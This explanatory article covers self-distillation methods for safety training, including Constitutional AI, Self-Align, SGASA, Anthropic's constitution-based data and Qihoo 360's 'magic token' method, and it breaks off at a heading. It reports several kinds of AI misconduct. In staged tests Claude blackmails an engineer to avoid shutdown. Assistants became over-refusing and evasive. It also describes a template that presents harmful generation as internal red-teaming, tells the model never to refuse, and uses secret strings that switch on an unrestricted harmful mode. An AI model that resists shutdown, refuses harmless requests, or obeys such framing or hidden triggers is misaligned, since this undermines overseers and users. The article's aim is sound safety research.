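# Self-distillation for safety training: language models that write their own safety labels and responses

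## What it means for a model to supply its own safety training data

Safety self-distillation is a family of methods for teaching a large language model to handle dangerous requests, using training data that the model itself produces. The model labels requests as harmful or harmless, writes the responses it will later train on, and in some versions judges those responses. Developers otherwise get this data from paid annotators or a larger model. An early related method appeared in 2021, and much of the work applying these methods to models that reason at length before answering dates from 2025 and 2026.

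### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

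Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. In instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. In preference training, which comes next, the model learns from comparisons in which one response is judged better than another. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

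Safety training mostly reuses the first two techniques on a different kind of prompt. The training data pairs a request for help with a weapon, for example, with a refusal or a response that steers the user toward something lawful. It also includes harmless prompts with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. Someone therefore has to decide which prompts are harmful and write the responses.

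### Why developers look for another source

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

Labelling harmful content can also harm the people who do it. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of how platforms warn workers about disturbing tasks, cites research documenting burnout, anxiety, depression and in some cases post-traumatic stress disorder among people who annotate and moderate such content. Interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of the teams that attack AI models to find their failures, said companies outsource the labelling of harmful outputs to very large contractors. One of them said the labels essentially serve to train automated labelling tools, so part of this work is already intended to replace human labelling.

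Copying from a stronger model avoids both problems but introduces others, including that model's norms. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, a paper from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) worry about "foreign alignment biases" in responses from an external teacher, meaning a different and usually larger model. They wrote data under two sets of rules, one built around American norms and one around Chinese regulation. Their worry is reasonable, but self-made data only partly addresses it, because the starting model (the model about to be trained, which also produces the data) carries its own makers' norms.

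The other problem with safety data written by a teacher model is that its style may not match the student's. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable different safety datasets were to the model that would train on them, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, text that the model had written itself scored 1.55, and a dataset written by a larger teacher scored 7.35. Training on unfamiliar text can damage other skills, and researchers call the loss of reasoning ability after safety training the safety tax. When Lee and colleagues trained the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B on safety data from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, its average on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 44.95% to 39.86%. The same data raised the average of Qwen3-8B from 76.08% to 78.68%,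 so teacher data does not always reduce reasoning ability.

A model's own responses can stop matching the model as training changes it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore counts fixed sets of a model's earlier responses among the mismatched sources of training data. The paper proposes on-policy training, which uses responses sampled from the model as it learns.

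### Learning from a copy

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. The student can imitate the teacher's finished text, or it can match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

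Take a case with only two outcomes, refusing and complying. The teacher $P$ refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1; the student $Q$ puts 0.5 on each. Then

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37.$$

If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence drops to about 0.04, and it is zero when the two agree. The divergence also depends on the order of the two models, so swapping student and teacher in the first example gives 0.51. Lambert shows that SFT on a fixed teacher's responses amounts to minimising the version with the teacher first (forward KL). On-policy distillation usually puts the student first (reverse KL) and scores text the student has sampled.

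In self-distillation, the teacher and student are copies of the same model. If both copies read the same prompt, the divergence between their outputs is zero, so the student learns nothing. Training a model on a large, unselected sample of its own answers doesn't help either, because the updates cancel out on average.

The usual solution is to give the copy that writes the data something the trained copy lacks, such as an instruction to refuse, a written safety policy, or several attempts with a filter that discards the bad ones. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) defines the method in these terms: the student sees only the question, the self-teacher also sees some extra context, and training pushes the student to answer as if it had seen that context too. Researchers often call the extra text privileged context.

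The choice of context makes a large difference. Kara and Ersoy trained a small model on mathematics problems, using a copy of the model as its teacher. They showed the teacher either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt. Average accuracy peaked at 30.56% with the solution and 35.83% with the critique, but the test had only 30 problems, so the exact gap deserves little weight. Although the teacher was a copy of the student, the critiques came from a separate model with 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, the usual measure of its size), compared with the student's 1.7 billion.

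### Context distillation, the simplest case

The simplest example is older than most of these terms. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) found that a pretrained model behaved like a polite and helpful assistant if it first read a long prompt containing fourteen invented conversations. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt, which was about 4,600 words long, without much tuning. But the model had to reread it every time, which used up computation and space in the model's limited input.

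They therefore trained the model to behave as though the prompt were always there. With $C$ for the prompt, $X$ for ordinary text, $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the one in training, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta)=D_{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Only the original model reads the prompt. Fine-tuning directly on the fourteen conversations would have a different effect, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with counting. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that texts tend to be lists starting from 1, and nothing in that training would lead it to open with 64.

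The researchers ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over an equal mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions. At each position, they stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens, then trained models of every size to match them. Strictly speaking, only the 52-billion-parameter model learned from itself, and the smaller models learned from a larger one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses the same method.

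The results were good for such a simple method. The prompt improved scores on questions about harm, even though none of its fourteen conversations showed the assistant turning down a harmful request. In the larger models, distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. Human raters chose the models that still had the prompt over the distilled ones about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation lost something.

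*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), which proposes a rival method, points out that even a perfectly distilled model can only equal the original model with its prompt. Selecting the best of several prompted answers for training can get past this limit if the selector is reasonably good, because the best answer will usually be better than a typical one.

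OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* applies the idea to safety. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety specification in front of the model, collects responses whose reasoning refers to it, deletes the specification from the data and fine-tunes on what remains. A reinforcement learning stage follows, in which a reward model with access to the policies scores the model's responses. Humans don't label the responses, but the method text that thezvi quotes in *On Deliberative Alignment* shows that the process starts from prompts already sorted into safety categories. Readers can easily overlook such inputs when a method is promoted as needing no teacher.

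### Three jobs a model can do for itself

A model can label the prompt, write candidate responses and judge them. Few methods assign all three tasks to the model, and those that do usually still take the prompts, the written rules and the final evaluation from other sources.

For the first job, the procedure comes from guard models, which are separate classifiers that mark prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give theirs a taxonomy of six risks, among them criminal planning, illegal weapons and self-harm, with a description of what falls under each. The model reads the taxonomy and the conversation and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as a score. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's guard models, asks whether the text violates a stated policy and compares the log-likelihoods ($LL$)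 of "Yes" and "No":

$$\text{score}=\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{LL(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha}$$

With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A larger $\alpha$ pulls the score towards one half. The developer then picks a threshold above which a prompt counts as harmful. Alternatively, the developer can sample the answer several times and take the majority. A starting model can follow the same steps without special training as a classifier, though this doesn't guarantee that its labels are accurate.

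Prompts and responses need separate labels because a safe prompt can get an unsafe response. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo.

The prompt "How do I get into a locked car without the key?" is more ambiguous. Most people who ask this have locked themselves out, but a few are thieves. Suppose the model, when asked whether the question falls under criminal planning, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.36 and "No" 0.44. The score is then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.44), or 0.45, so the prompt is labeled benign at a threshold of 0.5 but harmful at 0.4. Five answers sampled from the model could easily split three to two either way.

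The label determines what the model writes next. If the prompt is labeled benign, the model answers it, perhaps with the number of a breakdown service and an explanation of how locksmiths use a wedge and rod. If the prompt is labeled harmful, a method may get the model to write a refusal through refusal steering, which adds an instruction that the prompt is harmful and should be refused. A model working from a written policy might write something in between, such as a suggestion to call a locksmith who checks proof of ownership.

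In the third job, the model or a guard model checks the results. A guard model will probably pass the refusal, since it contains nothing dangerous. The overcautious prompt label then stays in the training data, and the model learns to refuse to help stranded drivers. A judge that compares the candidates for helpfulness as well as safety could rank the locksmith answer higher, but only if the earlier steps produced one.

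A method that filters its training data with a guard model also relies on earlier human judgments. Red-teamers at Meta, for example, labelled the 13,997 prompts and responses used to build Llama Guard.

### From judged responses to a trained model

The simplest way to use the judgments is rejection sampling, which means generating several responses, discarding the ones that fail and running SFT on the rest. Lee and colleagues tested a strict version that keeps a prompt only if all five sampled responses are safe. If the samples are independent, this filter keeps a prompt that the model handles safely 90% of the time in 59% of cases, and one that it handles safely half the time in only 3%. The remaining data therefore consists largely of prompts that the model already handled safely most of the time.

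Preference training also makes use of the failures. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example pairs a preferred response $y_w$ with a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_0(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_0(y_l|x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point $p_0$. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the locked car example, the preferred response might be the locksmith answer and the rejected one the flat refusal.

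### How researchers measure the result

Four sets of test prompts recur in this literature:

- HarmBench contains requests for harmful behaviour, in a standard form meant for comparing attacks and defences.
- StrongReject contains forbidden questions, and its makers wanted to separate attacks that draw out real help from those that draw out empty answers.
- WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests modelled on tricks that real users have tried. Researchers also take training prompts from it.
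- XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The safe ones measure over-refusal.

The usual measure for the first three is the share of prompts that draw a harmful response, often called the attack success rate. A guard model normally judges which responses are harmful, so its mistakes affect the measured rate.

A low rate of harmful responses means little without the XSTest result, which shows how often the model refuses safe prompts. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on ready-made refusals with almost no reasoning, its harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 68.44% to 43.85%, but its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 5.2% to 83.6%.

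Papers often call the model they start with the "base model", a term that elsewhere means a pretrained model with no post-training. Si and colleagues use it for Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training. When Lee and colleagues tested that model before training it themselves, it gave harmful responses to only 4.47% of StrongReject prompts, but to 38.35% of WildJailbreak prompts. A model like this already refuses most plainly worded harmful requests, and self-distillation can build on that behaviour. By contrast, the 52-billion-parameter model that Askell and colleagues started from had only its pretraining and the fourteen conversations.

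## Constitutional AI and Self-Align: a model applies written principles to its own answers

In early 2022 Anthropic trained its assistants on human judgments of helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses, a preference model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scored highly. The crowdworkers tended to prefer evasive responses to harmful prompts, and the assistant became evasive in general. When a user asked about the best career path for a woman, it apologised and declined to answer.

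In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human judgments of helpfulness but had a language model judge harm, guided by a short list of written principles, the "constitution". They wanted the assistant to explain its refusals, and they wanted training goals that a person could read, which isn't possible when the goals are spread across tens of thousands of labels.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" first tested how well language models could judge harm. The test used 438 pairs of responses. About half were new and deliberately subtle, including some where the worse response was the evasive one. Large models that reasoned step by step before choosing were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Accuracy was still rising with model size at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

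### Critique and revision

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it complies with most harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then append an instruction to identify what is harmful in that response, and the model writes a critique saying that hacking the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model advises against hacking the network. The training example pairs the original prompt with the rewritten response and leaves out the first response and the critique.

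Each principle pairs a critique instruction with a matching rewrite instruction. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them near-duplicates, and drew one at random for each round. The random draw sometimes produced odd results. In one printed example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the second critique describes this response as perfect. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned a child, and the last revision no longer mentions the law.

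Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a pretrained model wrote another 140,335 in the same style. Four rounds of revision on each of these 182,831 prompts gave about 731,000 revisions. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on all of them, mixed with the helpful model's responses to 135,296 ordinary prompts from crowdworkers. The helpful model, which also wrote the revisions, had already been trained with human feedback, unlike the model being fine-tuned.

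The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still usually less harmful than the original answers. In the largest models, asking directly for a rewrite worked almost as well as asking for a critique first, so most of the improvement probably came from the instruction to rewrite. Preference models trained on human labels scored each further revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

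### Preference labels from a multiple-choice question

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one with only pretraining, reads the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and a principle from a second list of 16. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The feedback model's input ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers turn the probabilities of (A) and (B) as the next token into a single score, much as ShieldGemma later did with "Yes" and "No".

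If the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.45 and (B) 0.15, (A)'s share of the total is 0.75, which becomes the label. A preference model normally gives each response a score $r$ and treats $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$ as the probability that A is better. A label of 0.75 therefore moves the gap between the scores towards $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A hard label of 1 would keep widening the gap, however unsure the feedback model was. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the soft labels.

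When the feedback model reasons step by step, it writes an argument that ends by naming an option, then gives that option nearly all the probability. Assistants trained on such labels learned to respond in more extreme ways. As a crude fix, the researchers limited the probabilities in labels produced this way to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than a range of 20% to 80%.

The 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harm joined 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness in training a single preference model. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as before.

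### The comparison with human labels

Crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose the better response at each turn, making more than 18,000 choices. After the first stage alone, the constitutional model was less helpful and more harmful than the assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. After reinforcement learning, the constitutional models were less harmful than that assistant at a given level of helpfulness.

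The comparison was not quite fair, though, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and the crowdworkers whose labels had trained the rival assistant had no such instruction. Part of the gap therefore reflects a change in what Anthropic asked people to value, and the experiment can't separate this from the switch to machine labels. Collecting new human labels under the new instruction would have settled it, but the method was meant to avoid that work. An automatic harmfulness score that did not come from these comparisons improved during training for both kinds of model.

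Training the constitutional models for too long made them harsh, or led them to add stock reassurances to most responses, such as telling users that they are "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

In *Constitutional AI*, the list of principles was the only human oversight of judgments about harm, though the abstract calls it the only human oversight overall. People also supplied the helpfulness labels, the worked examples of critiques and comparisons, and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts. The model that wrote the first responses had also learned from human feedback. Bai and colleagues expected that enough prompting of a pretrained model could make the helpfulness labels unnecessary, but left this for later work.

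### Self-Align starts from a pretrained model

Five months later, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried a similar method in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They started from Meta's pretrained model LLaMA-65B and called the resulting assistant Dromedary.

Self-critique works best in a model that already follows instructions. Self-Align instead gives the model 16 principles before it answers, along with five worked examples and a new question. In each example, the assistant first writes "internal thoughts" about which rules apply. For a question about who is president in 2025, it notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and cites the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. It then admits this limit in its answer. LLaMA continues the pattern for the new question, so it chooses the relevant rules itself, whereas Constitutional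 AI drew them at random. On a dangerous question, its choice of the rule called "ethical" serves as a prompt label.

LLaMA also wrote the questions, working from 175 seed tasks from an earlier project and 20 prompts aimed at questions a model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events or the law. The researchers called their use of the 20 prompts red-teaming, though their examples test the limits of the model's knowledge more than its willingness to help with harm. LLaMA generated 366,718 questions in total, and 258,878 question–answer pairs remained after the researchers removed low-quality answers.

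They then fine-tuned the original LLaMA on these pairs without the principles, the examples or the thoughts. This is context distillation again, but with finished text as the training target instead of stored probabilities. The resulting model gave very short answers and occasionally recited Wikipedia passages that didn't answer the question. So in the last step, they prompted this model to answer at length and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on 358,777 of the longer answers.

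Sun and colleagues count fewer than 300 lines of human text in Self-Align: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. By their count, OpenAI's InstructGPT needed 77,000 annotations. The Self-Align figure leaves out 910 canned question-and-answer exchanges, adapted from another project, that taught the resulting model, Dromedary, its own identity, but the total is still tiny with them included.

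On a multiple-choice test where the model picks the better of two responses, accuracy on the harmlessness questions rose from 71% for LLaMA to 91% for Dromedary, compared with 95% for ChatGPT. There are only about 50 harmlessness questions, so the gain is roughly ten questions. Accuracy on the honesty questions rose only from 72% to 74%. Recognising the safer response is also easier than producing one under pressure. Sun and colleagues mainly use printed samples to show how Dromedary itself responds to dangerous requests. In one, it declines to explain how to get into someone else's online accounts, while Alpaca, a model trained on an OpenAI model's answers, lists several methods. When GPT-4 judged general quality, Dromedary beat Alpaca but lost to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT conversations.

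The long answers lowered overall accuracy on the multiple-choice test from 85% to 83%, a drop the researchers called a "verbose tax". Dromedary also sometimes made up information, against its principles. When asked whether one can trust Asians, it gave precise polling figures and attributed them to three named surveys. These figures may well be invented, and the training process had no step to check them. Self-Align must also fit every principle into the model's input alongside the question, whereas Constitutional AI needs only one principle at a time.

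The same group's next method, *SALMON*, combined the two approaches. It trains a reward model on synthetic preferences and steers that model with human-written principles.

### A model that writes its own guideline

In both pipelines, people wrote the rules. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (SGASA), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have the model write the rules itself, because attackers keep inventing new disguises for harmful requests and a fixed policy may not cover the latest one. They published the method in November 2025 and tested it on three sizes of Qwen3 in the later revision described here.

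The model starts from a small set of prompts already labelled harmful or benign. It writes more prompts of each kind, checks each label several times, and keeps the prompts whose label most checks confirm. It then drafts a guideline for telling the two kinds apart and applies it to 100 prompts of each kind, starting each answer with a tag that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The model is then shown up to eight harmful prompts that it answered and eight benign ones that it refused, and is asked to rewrite the whole guideline. After four rewrites, the final guideline is chosen from the five versions. It is the one with the highest average of the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts and its answer rate on benign ones, measured on a separate set of prompts.

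In five of six settings, the model picked the guideline version that GPT-4o, an outside judge, scored highest on unseen prompts. With the chosen guideline in its input, Qwen3-8B handled 95.7% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts safely, up from 48.6%, and its refusals of benign ones barely increased.

The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with its own guideline than with a prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies, averaging 77.6% against 86.0% across harmful and benign WildJailbreak prompts. Its guideline allowed clearly fictional requests, and harmful requests are often disguised as fiction. The model could still follow a good guideline that it couldn't write itself. Its average rose to 92.8% when Wang and colleagues gave it the one written by the 8B model.

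Wang and colleagues also trained the guideline into the models. The model answered each prompt with the guideline in its input, and a rule-based check kept only refusals of harmful prompts and answers to benign ones. SFT then trained the model on those responses with the guideline removed from the prompts. Without the guideline in its input, the trained 8B model handled 90.0% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts safely. But it refused 16.7% of the benign ones, up from 3.3% before training, so including the guideline in the input worked better than training it into the model. A second training stage, using DPO, changed little. Attacks tailored to each model still succeeded 28% to 58% of the time against the best trained version.

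The same experiments included Self-Align as a baseline, and SFT with it left Qwen3-8B's WildJailbreak average unchanged at 72.6%. General principles that helped a pretrained model in 2023 probably add little to a model that has already been post-trained, at least against disguised requests.

SGASA still needs human judgment, because the people who label the seed prompts decide where the boundary lies. The model then puts their decisions into words. PolicyAlign, a 2026 method, instead starts from a policy that the developer supplies.

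### Claude's constitution as a source of training data

Anthropic has continued to develop its method and has used versions of it on its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind them. *Claude's Constitution* credits "several Claude models" among its authors, though the two lead authors are human.

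Anthropic says that Claude uses this constitution to produce training data. The data includes material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. The announcement doesn't give the amount of data or the share that people check. It also describes the data as useful for training future versions of Claude. When one version writes data for the next, the teacher is an earlier version of the student, so this is self-distillation only in a loose sense.

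Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues gave a more detailed account in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They wanted to stop Claude from behaving badly in staged tests where it acts on its own, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations only lowered the rate to 15%.

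A dataset about a tenth of that size worked far better. It consists of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafts a scenario based on a section of the constitution, then reviews and improves it. Next, it writes a response after being instructed to follow the constitution, rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section, and rewrites the response to fit that section. This is true self-distillation because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the data and trained on it.

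The final rewrite mattered most, cutting the rate of bad behaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without it, which was barely below the starting point. This step resembles the 2022 revision step, but uses a passage of explanation instead of a one-line principle. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten responses help because they explain why one action is better than another, but they admit that they don't fully understand several of their results. They also warn that their tests cover only a few specific scenarios and that the method can't replace well-designed reinforcement learning. The tests measure Claude's conduct as an agent, so they provide little evidence about how it handles requests for dangerous information.

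### Who supplied the six inputs

The table treats the advice data from *Teaching Claude Why* as a fourth pipeline. "Prompt labels" includes cases where the way prompts were collected determined their labels, so nobody labelled them individually.

| Input | Constitutional AI | Self-Align | SGASA | Claude advice data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Crowdworkers; a pretrained model wrote most of the harmful ones | LLaMA-65B, from 195 human seeds | Existing datasets for the seeds; Qwen3 for the rest | Claude, from sections of the constitution |
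| Prompt labels | Crowdworkers, who set out to write harmful or ordinary prompts | LLaMA-65B, by choosing which principles apply | Existing datasets for the seeds; Qwen3 by majority vote for the rest | None; every scenario is a dilemma by design |
| Rules | Anthropic researchers | The researchers | Qwen3, from the labelled seeds | Anthropic staff, with contributions from Claude |
| Responses | A model trained on human feedback, then the fine-tuned model | LLaMA-65B | Qwen3 | Claude |
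| Filter | None at first; then a feedback model for harm and crowdworkers for helpfulness | Removal of low-quality answers | A rule-based check for refusing or answering | Claude's own review and rewrite |
| Final evaluation | Crowdworkers | Public benchmarks and GPT-4 | GPT-4o, with a human check of some results | Anthropic's staged scenarios and automated audits |

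## Three answers to every prompt: the Qihoo 360 experiment

Constitutional AI starts from a harmful response and has the model rewrite it. At Qihoo 360, Si and colleagues had the model deliberately write a harmful response to each prompt, along with a constructive answer and a refusal, and trained it on all three. They wanted operators to be able to switch one model between these behaviours, so that a company wouldn't have to train and run a separate model for each purpose. The public would get constructive answers, prompts flagged by a separate moderation system would get refusals, and the company's own red-teamers would get unrestricted answers to help them find new attacks.

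### One template, three responses

Si and colleagues call their procedure multi-directional self-distillation. For each prompt, the starting model, Qwen3-8B, reads a template that describes three ways of handling a risky request. A "positive" response obeys the law and the safety policy, steers the conversation in a better direction and still gives useful detail. A "negative" response ignores the policy and gives users what they asked for. A "rejective" response declines politely and briefly. The template also contains the written policy, further instructions and the user's prompt. The model then fills in a record with six fields, one for reasoning and one for a response in each mode, starting with the positive response's reasoning.

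Qwen3-8B had already been through safety training and would normally refuse to write the unrestricted response. The template therefore presents the task as harmless internal red-teaming and instructs the model never to refuse. Attackers use similar framing in jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's safety training. The pipeline produced three responses for 10,977 of the 11,010 English prompts, though Si and colleagues don't report how many of the unrestricted responses were harmful.

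Another instruction is to respond normally to prompts that carry no risk. To follow it, Qwen3-8B has to decide whether each prompt is risky, but the record has no field for that decision. For the locked car question, the constructive field might contain ordinary advice or, if the model suspects theft, a warning about the law. Either way, the text enters the training data as the constructive answer, and no later step checks the model's implicit label for the prompt.

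### Labelling by construction

Constitutional AI needed a feedback model to choose the better of two responses. In the Qihoo 360 experiment, each response gets its label from the instruction that produced it, so no judge has to read it. Every prompt yields three preference pairs: constructive over unrestricted, constructive over refusing, and refusing over unrestricted.

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used this idea earlier, in *RLCD*. They gave a pretrained LLaMA model two versions of each conversation, one asking for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one, and labelled the first reply as better without checking. For comparison, they also had the model judge the same pairs. When LLaMA-7B wrote the data, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the unchecked labels to the one trained on the model's judgements in 86.0% of comparisons on harmlessness. When LLaMA-30B wrote it, the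 figure fell to 54.6%, and the judged labels did better on a separate story-outlining task.

The smaller model could write a clear contrast between two replies more reliably than it could recognise one, and the larger model was better at judging. Qwen3-8B is much newer and more capable than either, so a judge might have worked just as well for Qihoo 360, but Si and colleagues didn't test one.

Constructed labels are wrong whenever the model fails to follow its instruction. For example, a constructive response that includes a dangerous detail is still labeled as preferred. The two responses in a pair can also differ in ways unrelated to safety. Yang and colleagues kept their two prompts almost identical to limit this, but the Qihoo 360 template asks for detailed constructive responses and short refusals, so preference training on those pairs may partly teach the model to write more.

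The ranking also reflects a value judgment by the developers. It places a constructive response above a refusal for every prompt, so a plain refusal is never the best answer in the training data.

### Training with a secret switch

The English prompts came from a published NVIDIA safety dataset. A Chinese set added 16,521 prompts, also with three responses each. Si and colleagues made two copies of every safety example, one with reasoning and one without, so that the trained model could respond either way. To preserve the model's fluency, they mixed in 39,792 general English conversations from NVIDIA and 20,000 Chinese ones from their own company. NVIDIA's conversations came with answers already written, so the claim that the method needs no external teacher covers only the safety responses.

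Each mode has its own control string, which the paper calls a "magic token": eight random letters and digits placed in the system prompt, the operator's text that the model reads before the user's message. With $x$ for the prompt, $m$ for the string and $y$ for the response, training minimises the usual SFT loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,m,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid x,m).$$

This is a form of context distillation in which a short string replaces the long template in the input and determines which kind of response the model gives. The loss does not mark any response as bad, so the model learns to produce the harmful one as readily as the others when the input contains the corresponding string.

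To see whether the strings take effect immediately, Si and colleagues examined the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer. A classifier labelled each finished response as constructive, harmful or a refusal. For each response, let $a$ be the average distance between its first-token scores and those of responses with the same label, and $b$ the average distance to the nearest group with a different label. The separation is

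$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all responses. It is near zero when the groups overlap and approaches 1 when they are far apart. The model trained on all three modes scored 0.131 and the starting model 0.033. Distances of $a=0.40$ and $b=0.46$ would give about 0.13, so the groups still overlap considerably.

The comparison is uneven because the starting model answered 1,000 prompts in its ordinary way, while the trained model answered the same prompts three times, each time with a different string in its input. Giving the starting model three written instructions would have made a fairer baseline. The separation measure also has little to do with safety. A model trained with DPO scored −0.013, although it was among the safest in the experiment.

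### The English and Chinese scores

Qihoo 360's own classifier graded the responses. A harmful response scores 0, a refusal 1, and a response that is both safe and constructive 2. The final score is the percentage of available points, so a model that refuses everything gets 50. Si and colleagues checked 2,540 of the classifier's grades by hand and agreed with 97.5% of them. The averages below cover five English and four Chinese test sets. The same starting model was tested in both languages, but the other results come from a separate model for each language.

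| Model | English average | HarmBench | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.29 | 60.33 | 73.66 |
| Trained on constructive responses generated alone | 77.55 | 57.00 | 66.60 |
| Trained on constructive responses generated beside the other two | 93.03 | 77.33 | 89.13 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 97.58 | 93.17 | 92.80 |
| Trained on all three modes, constructive mode on | 97.55 | 94.83 | 95.03 |

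The most surprising result is the jump from 77.55 to 93.03 between two models. Both trained only on constructive responses, mixed with the same general conversations. They differed in whether Qwen3-8B had written each constructive response separately or as part of a set of three.

Si and colleagues attribute the better constructive responses to contrast, since the model also writes the responses they should differ from. But a language model writes from left to right, and the constructive response comes first in the record, so it can't have drawn on the finished harmful response or refusal. Any contrast must have come from the template's descriptions of the three modes or from Qwen3-8B's reasoning before it began to fill in the record.

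A simpler explanation is that the template gives refusals a separate field. A safety-trained model asked for a safe answer to a dangerous request will often just refuse. With refusals in their own field, the constructive field has to contain something more useful, which earns twice as much credit as a refusal. A model loses one point for each percent of its responses that are harmful and half a point for each percent that are refusals. A score of 77.55 could therefore mean that about 22% of responses were harmful and none were refusals, or that about 45% were refusals and none were harmful. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for this model, so some of the improvement may be in style rather than safety.

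The instructions may also have been worded differently. The paper prints the template for three responses but not the one for constructive responses alone. A cleaner experiment would keep the template fixed and remove two of the modes from the record, or put the constructive response last. The experiment shows that asking for all three responses produced much better training data, with a gain of 15 points in English and 23 in Chinese, but it doesn't show why.

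NVIDIA's dataset came with responses to the English prompts. Training on those gave 86.25, between the two self-written versions, so self-written data was not better in itself. The way Qwen3-8B was prompted made more difference than who wrote the responses.

The later gain, from 93.03 to 97.55, is easier to interpret because training kept the same constructive responses and added the other two modes. But this also tripled the number of safety examples and introduced the control strings. DPO reached practically the same English score using preference pairs, so the main advantage of training on all three modes together is that it takes one stage instead of two.

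### What outside evaluators found

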